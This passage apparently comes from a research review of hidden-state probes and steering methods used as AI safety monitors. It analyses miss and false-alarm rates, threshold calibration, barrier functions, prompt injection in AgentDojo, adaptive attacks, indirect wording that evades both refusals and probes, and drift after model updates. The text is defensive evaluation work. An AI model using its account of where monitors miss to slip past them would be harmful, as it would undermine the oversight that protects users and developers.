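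The mathematics works equally well for either version. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, cap whichever error the user considers worse. In their cancer diagnosis example, that error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Some work on language models also limits missed detections. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines risk as the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail lets through, and utility as the share of harmless inputs it passes.

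In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a monitor under both constraints, using scores from a separate model that checks each step of a mathematical solution. When they capped the share of wrong solutions that the monitor could miss, the measured miss rate stayed within the cap, but a tight cap produced many false alarms. They knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate.

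The availability of data may explain much of the preference for false-alarm budgets. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless cases for setting a threshold, but a cap on misses requires harmful cases that resemble the ones the system will meet, and those are scarce and partly under attackers' control. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) adds that methods which set a threshold from the ranks of known positive (here, harmful) cases cannot estimate how much further the threshold must move to catch cases outside the range of the known ones.

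### Token, response or whole task

Both constraints apply to error rates per case, but the probe scores states. Under the any-step rule assumed so far, one flagged state flags the whole response.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each step of a harmless response has a false-alarm rate p, and the steps are independent, the response's false-alarm rate over n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A harmful response is missed only if the probe misses every step. The table uses a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate per step.

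| Steps | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | Misses, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.24% | 30% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.0006% | 30% |
| 20 | 64.2% | less than 0.0001% | 30% |

With ten steps, the miss rate for the response is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, if the errors are independent. It is 30% if a probe that misses one step misses them all, and somewhere between the two if errors only tend to occur together. The false-alarm rate over ten steps is 5% if the errors always coincide, 40.1% if they are independent, and as high as 50% if no two ever occur in the same response.

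Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic about false alarms and very optimistic about misses. It is also implausible for hidden states, since neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context. Suppose the probe never recognises one kind of request, which accounts for 10% of harmful responses, and independently misses 22% of steps in the others. The overall miss rate per step is about 30%, but the miss rate per response is about 10% and barely falls as responses get longer. A developer who has measured only the per-step rate, and has no evidence about how the errors coincide, can claim only that the per-response miss rate is at most 30%, not the 6 in a million that independence would imply.

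Checking more steps can also increase false alarms. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) proves a bound on this any-step rule, which implies that the rule can improve detection mainly by allowing more false alarms, unless the individual steps contain more evidence. If errors were independent across tokens, a 5% false-alarm rate for harmless 200-token responses would require a rate of only about 0.026% per token. Tokens are far from independent, so the allowable per-token rate is higher, but a threshold chosen for single tokens can still be badly wrong for whole responses.

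In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models checked written reasoning one step at a time and rejected a trace if they objected to any step. The share of acceptable traces that passed ranged from 17.8% for one monitor to 96.7% for another, and weaker monitors generally rejected more of them. These monitors read text rather than hidden states, but the rule for combining their decisions is the same.

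The remedy is to choose the threshold using error rates for the unit that matters, such as a response or a task. Under the any-step rule, the probe flags a response exactly when the lowest score in the response falls below τ. A developer can therefore treat that lowest score as the response's score, draw the ROC curve for responses, and read off both error rates at each threshold. These rates already account for the dependence between tokens. The same method works for a task, using the lowest score across all its responses.

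Another option is to combine the scores less strictly, for example by averaging them. Kramár and colleagues compared probes that average over every token with probes that take the highest-scoring token or the highest average over a short window. Their scores rise with danger, so their highest score corresponds to the lowest score here. Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt, and taking the maximum avoids this. An invariance guarantee, however, requires the lowest score, because it must cover every state, and some states can fall outside C even when the average score is acceptable.

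Counting detections per response also leaves out when each detection happened. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematical tests, the monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through the sequence on average. Counting such a response as detected makes sense if the system can withhold it, but is too generous if the user has already read the first half or the controller can only steer what comes next.

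### Four tests at a fixed false-alarm budget

Gao tested, in four settings, how well a good AUROC predicts alarm performance when the threshold is set on whole units and then kept fixed. In Models Under Pressure (MUP), the monitor identifies inputs that describe high-stakes situations. In LASR, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before the model generates its first word. The other two settings involve agents, which are language models that act through software tools. AgentDojo plants instructions in a tool's output, and the monitor predicts whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail at its task.

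Only AgentDojo comes close to testing whether a probe can predict a harmful outcome. In the LASR setting, a "miss" is a refusal that the monitor failed to predict, which is hardly a safety failure. The settings share the same procedure. Gao compared a text-based monitor, an activation-based monitor, and a joint monitor that combines the two.

Gao set the thresholds using calibration cases that were not used to fit the monitors. From each harmless case, Gao kept only the most suspicious score, then chose the most sensitive threshold for which a 95% confidence bound on the false alarm rate, calculated from the ranks of those scores, was within a limit of 5% or 10%. The thresholds stayed fixed during the test. If the calibration set was too small for any threshold to meet this limit, the monitor raised no alarms.

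| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% budget | False alarms and detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUP, joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, activation at last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation at last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

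Gao had required 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. The reasons differ, and the table alone does not reveal them.

In MUP, the locked threshold was much stricter about false alarms than the budget required. Only 69 harmless calibration inputs were available, so the 5% threshold had to be set at the score of the most suspicious one, and the test produced false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless inputs. The 64.2% detection rate is thus what the developer can get with a guarantee from that much data. At a true false-alarm rate of 5%, detection would probably be higher. In LASR, which had 372 harmless calibration cases, the threshold was closer to the budget. Even a 5% threshold without the confidence allowance detected only 74.8%, so Gao attributes that failure mainly to overlap between the two groups' scores.

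The starkest result is from AgentDojo, where the monitor that averages activations had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the 5% budget caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions. This gap is partly due to the two measures using different units. Gao ran each case ten times and computed the AUROC over single attempts, but the threshold had to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case. A harmful attempt can therefore score higher than most safe attempts and still fall below the threshold. With only 38 cases, catching none is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. But the other monitors caught only one or two of the 38.

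Detection rates change considerably with the number of attempts in a case. When Gao treated one attempt as the whole case and recalibrated, detection at the 5% budget rose from 5.3% to 35.7% for the text-based monitor and from 2.6% to 14.3% for the joint monitor. These figures come from 14 harmful cases. They also apply to a different deployment, in which the agent gets one try rather than ten, so they cannot replace the main result.

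At the 10% budget, the thresholds failed in the other direction, allowing too many false alarms. The text-based and joint monitors raised false alarms in 20.0% of the AgentDojo cases with a safe attempt, and the last-token activation monitor did so in 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had about a 0.17% chance of exceeding the budget by at least this much. The more likely explanation is that the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks.

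Other studies report similar overshoots. In robotics, *RESCUE* (2026) describes a monitor that ranked failures well but had a 26.5% false-alarm rate at a 5% target. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of harmless instructions, but their linear probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts reduced false alarms, but on Llama-2 it also lowered average detection from 95.4% to 70.5%, because much of the earlier detection had depended on exceeding the 5% target.

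When a threshold is set to cap the miss rate, the rate can also rise above that cap if future harmful cases differ from the calibration cases or if a model update changes the activations. Extra misses are harder to notice than extra false alarms because users complain about refused requests but rarely report harmful answers they wanted.

Gao could not test detection on ST-WebAgentBench because there were only 23 independent harmless calibration cases. The method needs at least 59 to support a 5% threshold and 29 to support a 10% one. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

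Activations can still be useful. In MUP, adding them to the text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% false-alarm budget from 37.8% to 64.2%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957. The AUROC can even fall when detection at the chosen budget improves. When Gao fitted the LASR activation monitor to the part of the ROC curve with at most 10% false alarms, the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. Gao treats this as exploratory because the test results were already known, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced detection.

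The study has several limits, most of which Gao states. MUP and LASR are retrospective, and 207 of the 969 LASR test requests also appear in the training data (on the remaining 762, joint detection at the 5% budget was 70.6%). AgentDojo had 38 harmful cases, two short of the preset minimum. Both agent tests used activations from one layer of one model, and AgentDojo covers a single attack in four simulated workplaces. At the 5% budget, every detection came from one of those workplaces. Gao did not test adaptive attacks on the monitors, or measure the harm from false alarms or the benefits of intervening. The four settings are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often activation monitors fail, but they do show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still have very poor detection.

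### What a safety margin absorbs

An exact threshold leaves no room for error, so a natural precaution is to keep states some distance from it. Singh and colleagues build this into the barrier condition for their idealised transformer. Let d be the clearance, the amount by which the toxicity score lies below its limit. An ordinary barrier filter keeps d at or above zero and may let the state hover just inside the boundary. Singh and colleagues choose a margin ε and a larger target clearance d_c, and add a function that penalises closeness to the margin, such as

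V(d) = ln(d / (d − ε)).

This is a barrier Lyapunov function. With ε = 0.1, it is about 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101, and it grows without limit as d approaches 0.1. The controller must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −k[V(d) − V(d_c)],

with k a positive constant. Whenever the clearance is below its target, V has to fall, which pushes the state away from the boundary. Since V stays finite, d never reaches ε. The clearance never drops below its starting value or d_c, whichever is smaller, provided that the state starts beyond the margin, is not approaching it too fast, and stays where the controller can influence the score.

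In Singh and colleagues' two-token simulation, with ε = 0.1 and d_c = 0.3, adding the margin increased the median closest distance to the boundary from 0.080 to 0.340, but it also raised the controller's average effort from 0.43 to 24.2. When they added adversarial disturbances of size 0.10 to the control input, the margin reduced the share of trials in which the state crossed the boundary from 55% to 18%. At size 0.20, it reduced the share only from 78% to 65%.

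A margin can also absorb errors in the score, but only up to its own size. If a harmful state has a true clearance of −0.2 and the filter scores it at 0.35, any margin above 0.35 would exclude it. But the error is 0.55, and the margin would have to exceed 0.55 to guarantee that no harmful state gets through when errors can be that large. No state in the simulation would satisfy such a margin, because the largest possible clearance there is 0.5.

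For classifying states, a margin is a stricter threshold. Requiring b(h) ≥ τ + ε removes from the safe set the harmful states that score between τ and τ + ε, along with the harmless ones in the same band. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the misses lie. Probe B's misses cluster at the low end of the harmless range, and a modest margin could remove them all. Probe A's misses score above every harmless state, so a margin large enough to remove them would also remove every harmless state. The prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised against a probe were closer to A's misses, since they scored in the normal range for harmless prompts.

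## How often linear and nonlinear probes miss

A nonlinear probe should miss fewer harmful cases than a linear one if the harmful states fill a region with a curved boundary. Tran and colleagues tested this for BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B, using the 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. For each category, they trained one barrier as the usual five-layer network and another as a linear probe, both on the same 320 prompts. They tested the barriers on another 80 prompts per category, 1,120 in all, and steered with α = 1.

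| How the controller combines the 14 barriers | Harmful output, linear barriers | Harmful output, neural barriers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.77% | 22.77% |
| Log-sum-exp merge, κ = 0.01 | 2.89% | 0.86% |
| Numerical optimisation over all barriers | 8.87% | 1.82% |
| The two most violated barriers only | 12.44% | 10.60% |

These percentages are harm rates after steering, R, which give only an upper bound on the miss rate β. R is at least πβ, where π is the base rate of harm, so β is at most R/π. With π at 22.77%, the neural barriers under the log-sum-exp merge missed at most 3.8% of the harmful cases, and the linear ones at most 12.7%. The true miss rates could be much lower, because R also counts responses that the barriers flagged but the correction failed to repair. Linear barriers may also be worse at correction, since each one pushes every state in the same direction, whereas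 a neural barrier's gradient depends on the state.

The merging rule matters at least as much as the shape of the boundary. With neural barriers, changing κ alone varied the harm rate between 0.71% and 9.02%. Tran and colleagues tested neural barriers at twelve values of κ but report linear barriers only at κ = 0.01, so linear barriers might do better at a different value. A single neural barrier, trained only on the defamation category, reduced harmful output across all 14 categories to 2.95%, about the same as the 14 linear barriers combined.

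This experiment also lacks a refusal rate for harmless prompts. Qwen2-1.5B often refused harmless prompts at α = 1 with the HarmBench barriers, so some of the reduction in harm here may come from steering too much, with either kind of barrier.

In a second comparison, on HarmBench, Tran and colleagues trained the Safety Polytope, which uses linear constraints, on the same data. Attacks succeeded between 5.35% and 23.91% of the time against the Safety Polytope, depending on the model, and at most 1.28% of the time against BarrierSteer. On Gemma-2-9B, the Safety Polytope's attack success rate stayed between 8.00% and 8.50% when its main penalty weight was raised from 1 to 20, which Tran and colleagues take as a sign that linear boundaries are the bottleneck. That is plausible, but the two systems also correct states differently, and the experiment with fixed corrections on Gemma-2-9B showed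 how much the correction matters.

### Misses at a 1% false-alarm threshold

Other studies count misses directly, setting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on hidden states averaged over a prompt's tokens. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a linear probe that reads the last token of a request and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each input token. The table also includes the linear probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on attack prompts.

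| Study and probe | Harmful prompts tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim, linear | 2,000 from Aegis 2.0 | 58–63%, six models |
| Shire and Kim, linear | 2,000 or 4,000 from WildGuardMix | 17–30%, eleven models |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, linear | Twelve attack families, 19 to 500 prompts each | 58–81%, four models |
| Karne, linear | 647 requests, bluntly worded | 6% |
| Karne, attention | The same, bluntly worded | 1% |
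| Karne, linear | The same, indirectly worded | 57% |
| Karne, attention | The same, indirectly worded | 55% |

Miss rates range from 1% to 81% and depend more on the choice of test prompts than on the choice of probe. On Llama-3-8B, Shire and Kim's linear probe missed 58% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0 and 30% of those in WildGuardMix, with a separate probe and threshold for each dataset. Miss rates can be even lower for other subjects. Shire and Kim cite a test in which a probe for deceptive responses missed 4% of them on one dataset at a 1% false-alarm rate.

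So a developer can't look up "the miss rate of a linear probe" and put it into the formula for residual harm. The table also counts harmful prompts, not harmful responses, so a prompt that the probe accepts but the model would refuse counts as a miss, even though it adds nothing to πβ.

### Probes built for production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system with linear probes built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A probe screens every exchange between a user and the model as the model writes. If the probe flags the exchange, a second stage makes the decision, using a probe and a separately trained classifier. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it affect users, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. An earlier system had refused 0.38%.

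A single probe held to a false-alarm rate that low would probably miss a lot. The cascade eases this problem because a first-stage flag only sends the exchange to a second stage for another check. An exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first stage needs a very low miss rate, and allowing more false alarms helps it achieve one. In an earlier version with no probes, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. BarrierSteer can tolerate fewer false alarms because each flag changes the text a user receives.

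Anthropic's testers also spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the finished system in search of a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful requests. The eight target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No strategy obtained answers to all eight in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Anthropic also counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which it defined as attacks that obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an undefended model's. The cascade without probes had five in 569,000 queries, and the version with probes had a lower rate.

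This is good evidence that the system takes a lot of effort to break. It isn't a miss rate, though, because an attack that obtains one dangerous answer does not count as a high-risk vulnerability, and the queries include many attempts at the same few questions. The result also measures the whole cascade rather than any one part of it. Kramár and colleagues' study of Gemini probes, which Shire and Kim note informed probes that Google deployed, raises a similar difficulty because they chose thresholds using a weighted error that combines misses with false alarms.

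During training, BarrierSteer copies a response's label to every token. Anthropic instead averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens and weights the loss towards the tokens that matter most, so the probe can score the opening of a response as harmless even if the response later becomes harmful. This probably produces a better detector. But the averaged score depends on several hidden states, so it does not define a safe set of single states, and a barrier condition for invariance would have to apply to the whole window.

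### Requests that the model answers

A probe that flags a request the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm. Karne therefore measured how often safety monitors catch the requests a model answers.

The test uses 647 harmful requests from three public datasets. Each request appears in three wordings with the same intent. The blunt wording states the aim outright, the direct one states it plainly, and the indirect one only implies it. Language models wrote the versions missing from the datasets, and automated judges and human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. Karne gave Gemma-4-31B-IT every version eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

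Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form, 71 in their direct form and 340 in their indirect form. It refused 344 of the requests every time they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly. Karne had two automated graders assess these answers against the original request, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful. This suggests that softer wording usually did not make a request harmless to answer.

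With thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the attention probe missed 259 of the 344 requests (75%) and the linear probe missed 270 (78%). Four classifiers that read the text of the requests missed between 153 and 321.

Both probes have much higher miss rates when only the requests that Gemma answered are counted. The attention probe missed 6% of the 647 directly worded requests, but 32% of the 71 that Gemma answered. The linear probe missed 21% and 65%, respectively. Since β counts only cases that end in harmful text, the rate on answered requests is closer to the β in the residual-harm formula. A benchmark that includes many refused requests will underestimate β.

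Karne's explanation is that refusal and the probes depend on related signals. Karne scored each request by how far its activations point in a "harmfulness" direction, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Refused requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, and answered ones between 1.2 and 1.5. When a request was worded softly enough for the model to answer, its score also fell. Even a threshold low enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts missed half of the answered indirect requests, compared with 14% of the refused ones.

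This makes the misses systematic, which weakens any argument that the model's own refusals will catch what the probe lets through. With the total false-alarm rate held at 1%, all seven of the monitors Karne tested, used together, let through 184 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 let through by the best single monitor.

The 75% figure should not be used directly as β in the formula. Karne's probes read the request before the model had written anything, and a probe that also reads the response has more chances to flag it. The 344 requests are also deliberately difficult, since each one draws a refusal when put bluntly. And a request counts as answered even if seven of the eight responses were refusals. The experiment does show that a probe's misses can be concentrated on the requests where they do damage. The main results also held when Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the protected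 model.

### Traffic unlike the calibration data

A probe's error rates can change when its users change, even if the probe stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated linear probes to a 5% false-alarm rate on curated instructions from a collection called Dolly. On real users' prompts from WildChat, the rate was between 15.2% and 25.6%. Part of the reason is that the probes' training data included Dolly instructions as harmless examples. The probes gave such prompts unusually safe scores, so a threshold based on them flagged too many harmless prompts from other users.

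The excess false alarms hid misses on all four models, as resetting the threshold on real users' prompts revealed.

| Model | Missed, threshold from curated prompts | Missed, threshold from real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.0% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.5% | 59.7% |

Both columns describe a working probe, at different points on the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. The developer in the left-hand column does not know which point the system is at. If that developer later reduces false alarms because users complain, the miss rate rises to the value in the right-hand column.

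Harmful traffic can change as well. One of the attack families, SAA, appends a string of text to a harmful request. At the 5% setting, the linear probe caught essentially none of these prompts on three of the four models and 46.6% of them on Mistral. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested the detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with stored examples, using 850 different requests with SAA strings attached. None of the strings was optimised against the detector, but on Llama-3 it caught only 0.7% of the requests. It caught 96.9% of the same requests without the strings, so it could recognise the requests and the added text caused the misses.

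### Model updates under a frozen probe

A developer who upgrades the language model but keeps the old probe faces another problem, because the same prompt now produces different hidden states. Shire and Kim measured the effect in 18 comparisons covering 16 updates between publicly available models. They trained a linear probe on the older model, set its threshold at a 1% false alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to the newer model.

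The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other seven. The miss rate fell in all ten comparisons where false alarms at least doubled, because the newer model's states for both harmful and harmless prompts lay further towards the flagged side. The largest change came from replacing Mistral-7B v0.1 with its instruction-tuned version, which raised false alarms on Aegis 2.0 from 1.01% to 15.12% and reduced misses from 60.4% to 20.9%.

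Only one comparison went in the other direction, and it is more worrying for a safety guarantee. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the miss rate on WildGuardMix rose from 26.2% to 63.5%. Users would have noticed only fewer false alarms. The developer would not have spotted the problem from the AUROC either, since it fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

A shift in the scores is enough to cause failures like these. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations from their mean, so the probe flags 1% of them. If an update moves all the scores, harmful and harmless, 1.3 standard deviations towards the threshold, the probe flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The AUROC does not change, because every prompt keeps its rank. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the new mean and spread reproduced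 the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases for which they had registered the prediction in advance.

It is less clear how often updates cause trouble. Eight of the ten large rises in false alarms came from the study's first phase, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and gave both raw text. The second phase, in which most models received prompts in their own chat format, is closer to a normal upgrade of a deployed chatbot. Three of its nine comparisons crossed one of the two limits. A single case of rising misses isn't enough to tell whether such cases are rare.

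The simplest way to repair a probe after a model update is to rescore stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold. In the first phase, this brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate. It doesn't restore the old miss rate, though. After the Mistral-7B v0.1 update, the repaired probe missed 64.9% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, up from about 60%. The developer needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the new miss rate, and also needs to protect the stored prompts from contamination. When ten high-scoring harmful prompts were hidden among the 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, the reset threshold let through at least 98% of harmful prompts.

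### Attackers who optimise against the defence

Over repeated runs against BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B, static attacks, whose prompts are not adjusted to the defence, had an average success rate of 0%. Adaptive attacks averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs.

Tran and colleagues write that their main results use a steering strength of α = 0.01. But in their full results by strength, the main figures for Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-2-7B match those for α = 0.1 in every column. Only the Qwen2-1.5B figures match those for 0.01. The table gives attack success at both strengths, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

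| Model and type of attack | No defence | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, static | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, adaptive | 70% | 73.0% ± 1.1 | 53.0% ± 23.0 |
| Ministral-8B, static | 51.2% | 8.6% ± 14.9 | 0.8% ± 1.9 |
| Ministral-8B, adaptive | 74% | 61.3% ± 11.0 | 19.6% ± 2.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, static | 6.1% | 1.3% ± 1.9 | 1.3% ± 2.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, adaptive | 72% | 18.7% ± 14.5 | 1.6% ± 0.9 |
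| Qwen2-1.5B, static | 23.9% | 0.7% ± 0.5 | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, adaptive | 62% | 24.8% ± 1.8 | 12.7% ± 13.6 |

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B at seven strengths between 0.001 and 1.0. Adaptive attacks succeeded 70% of the time with no defence. The most favourable result with BarrierSteer was 53%, at strength 0.1, but its spread easily includes 70%. At the other six strengths, the success rate was between 64% and 73%, and at the strength named in the text it was slightly higher than with no defence. These results make it hard to conclude that BarrierSteer protects Gemma-2-9B against adaptive attacks.

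The method does protect the other three models. At α = 0.1, adaptive attacks on Llama-2-7B almost stopped working, and their success rate on Ministral-8B fell by nearly three quarters. The stronger setting had little effect on how often Llama-2-7B and Ministral-8B refused harmless prompts, but it roughly doubled Qwen2-1.5B's refusal rate on them, from 29.4% to 60.1%. The results do not explain why Gemma-2-9B is so different.

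The static tests are also easier than they look. Tran and colleagues tested on 80 harmful behaviours that were absent from training, but the prompts came from the same nine attack methods that had produced the training data. The adaptive attack was both absent from the barriers' training data and optimised against them, so some of the gap between 0% and 53% might appear with any new attack method, adaptive or not.

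Even on static attacks, an average over runs can hide a bad probe. When BarrierSteer defends Ministral-8B against one attack method, the attack success rate over five runs has a mean of 6.50% and a standard deviation of 14.53 points. Because success rates can't be negative, these figures are possible only if the attack always failed in four runs and succeeded 32.5% of the time in the fifth. A certificate has to be based on the miss rate of the particular probe in use, which could be far from the average over several trainings.

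### Whether a more expressive probe removes misses

Extra flexibility seems to help most with cases that resemble the training data. The comparison of linear and neural barriers fits this pattern, since training and test prompts came from the same 14 categories. Karne's two probes fit it too. Among the directly worded requests that Gemma answered, the linear probe detected 35% and the attention probe 68%. Among the indirectly worded ones, the rates were 21% and 22%. The attention probe also reads the whole input and not just the last token, so the improvement on direct wording may come partly from the extra information.

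Totals like these can't show whether a better probe removes misses or replaces them with others. On the 344 requests, the linear probe missed 270 and the attention probe missed 259. The attention probe might have caught everything the linear probe caught plus 11 more, but the published counts are also consistent with it catching 85 requests that the linear probe missed and missing all 74 that the linear probe caught. The difference would matter to an attacker who knows which requests the new probe misses.

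A detector's misses can shift when its stored or training examples change. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples in their comparison-based detector with examples shaped like the SAA attack. On Llama-3, detection of SAA prompts at the 5% setting rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell only from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

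Using a more flexible probe does not protect against model updates either. Shire and Kim repeated their first phase with a small neural network in place of the linear probe. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in seven of nine comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probe, and the changes were similar in size. The network had only one hidden layer, so a larger one might do better, but this result gives no reason to expect that.

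Broader training data may be more promising. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers, on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its detection of answered requests rose from 24% to 98%. Retraining on the same data without the extra wordings raised it only to 42%. The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings reduced these false positives and left detection at 89%. A more common remedy, adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous, made the classifier discount indirect phrasing and undid its gains on other benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that the same training would have the same effect on a hidden-state probe.

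## Calibration and the meaning of a probe's probability

Because miss rates vary so much between test sets, a developer might prefer to read the risk of each case directly from its score. This works only if the probe is calibrated. Many probes pass the raw score through a sigmoid, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the result looks like a probability of harm even when the probe is not calibrated.

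### What calibration requires

Let s be a harm score, the probe's estimate of the probability that a case is harmful. It runs in the opposite direction to b(h), so the probe accepts a case when s is at or below a cut-off c. (Setting b = 1 − s and τ = 1 − c gives the earlier rule.) The probe is calibrated if, for every value p that the score takes,

P(harmful | s = p) = p.

When a probe is calibrated, 30% of the cases it scores at 0.3 are harmful, as are 0.2% of the cases it scores at 0.002. Calibration depends on the population of cases and on the judge of what counts as harmful, so a probe can be calibrated for one group of users and badly miscalibrated for another.

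Calibration and ranking quality are separate properties of a probe. A probe that scores every case at the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish between cases, so its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every score from a calibrated probe breaks its calibration but doesn't change how it ranks cases.

A probe's probability is also an average over all cases with the same score. Suppose 99,000 cases score 0.002 and 198 of them are harmful. The probe is calibrated at that score even if all 198 are the same kind of request, one that produces harmful text every time. An attacker who discovers that kind of request can send more of them, and the probe will still score them at 0.002.

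### The miss rate that calibrated scores imply

If a probe is calibrated, its scores alone determine its miss rate. The average score E[s] equals the base rate π, because each score is the share of harmful cases at that score. For the same reason, the share of all cases that are both harmful and accepted is the average of s counted only over accepted cases, E[s·1(s ≤ c)], where 1(s ≤ c) is 1 for an accepted case and 0 otherwise. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

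β = E[s·1(s ≤ c)] / E[s].

For example, a calibrated probe might score 99% of cases at 0.002 and the other 1% at 0.9, with a cut-off of 0.5. In 100,000 cases, the counts would be as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, s = 0.002 | 198 | 98,802 | 99,000 |
| Flagged, s = 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Each case the probe accepts has only a 0.2% chance of being harmful, and the probe classifies 99.7% of all cases correctly. But it accepts so many cases that it still misses 198 of the 1,098 harmful ones, or 18%.

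Calibration does provide a useful bound. Every accepted case has a risk of at most c, so misses contribute at most c to the residual harm rate, and πβ ≤ c. To hold the miss rate to 0.5% at a base rate of 2%, it is enough to set c at 0.0001. Checking that cases with such scores really are harmful only once in 10,000 would take labels for tens of thousands of them. (Conformal thresholds do not need calibrated scores.)

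### LiSeCo's constraint and correction

One steering method builds its guarantee on a probe's probability. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, attach a separate linear probe to each of several layers of a language model. Each probe estimates how likely the text is to have an unwanted attribute, such as toxicity. If h is the hidden state at a layer and w holds that layer's probe weights, the constraint is

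σ(w·h) ≤ p,

where the user chooses the limit p. If the state already satisfies the constraint, the controller leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector that brings the score down to the limit:

θ = [(ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·h) / ‖w‖²] w.

For example, let w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² is 25, and let h = (1, 0.5). Then w·h is 5 and the probe's estimate is 99.3%. With p = 0.01, the target for w·h is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.60. The correction is about (−1.15, −1.54), which moves the state to about (−0.15, −1.04) and lowers the estimate to exactly 1%.

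The correction puts the state on the boundary because the boundary is flat. Cheng and Amo Alonso first try to choose all the layers' corrections together, but that problem has no simple solution, so they solve each layer separately. The total change may then be larger than necessary, but every constraint still holds. They correct the states from about layer 8 onwards, where the probes' accuracy levels off. In their tests on three models, the corrected states scored within the chosen range for toxicity, negative sentiment and language. Measured by the probes, LiSeCo therefore satisfies the enforcement premise that BarrierSteer could only approximate.

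### The guarantee "in probability"

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, an earlier abstract on the method, describes the intervention as guaranteed "(in-probability)" to steer trajectories away from regions with undesired meanings. Cheng and Amo Alonso write in their introduction that the solution "ensures outputs fall within a target attribute range", but they note in the same paragraph that a guarantee about the text needs rigid assumptions.

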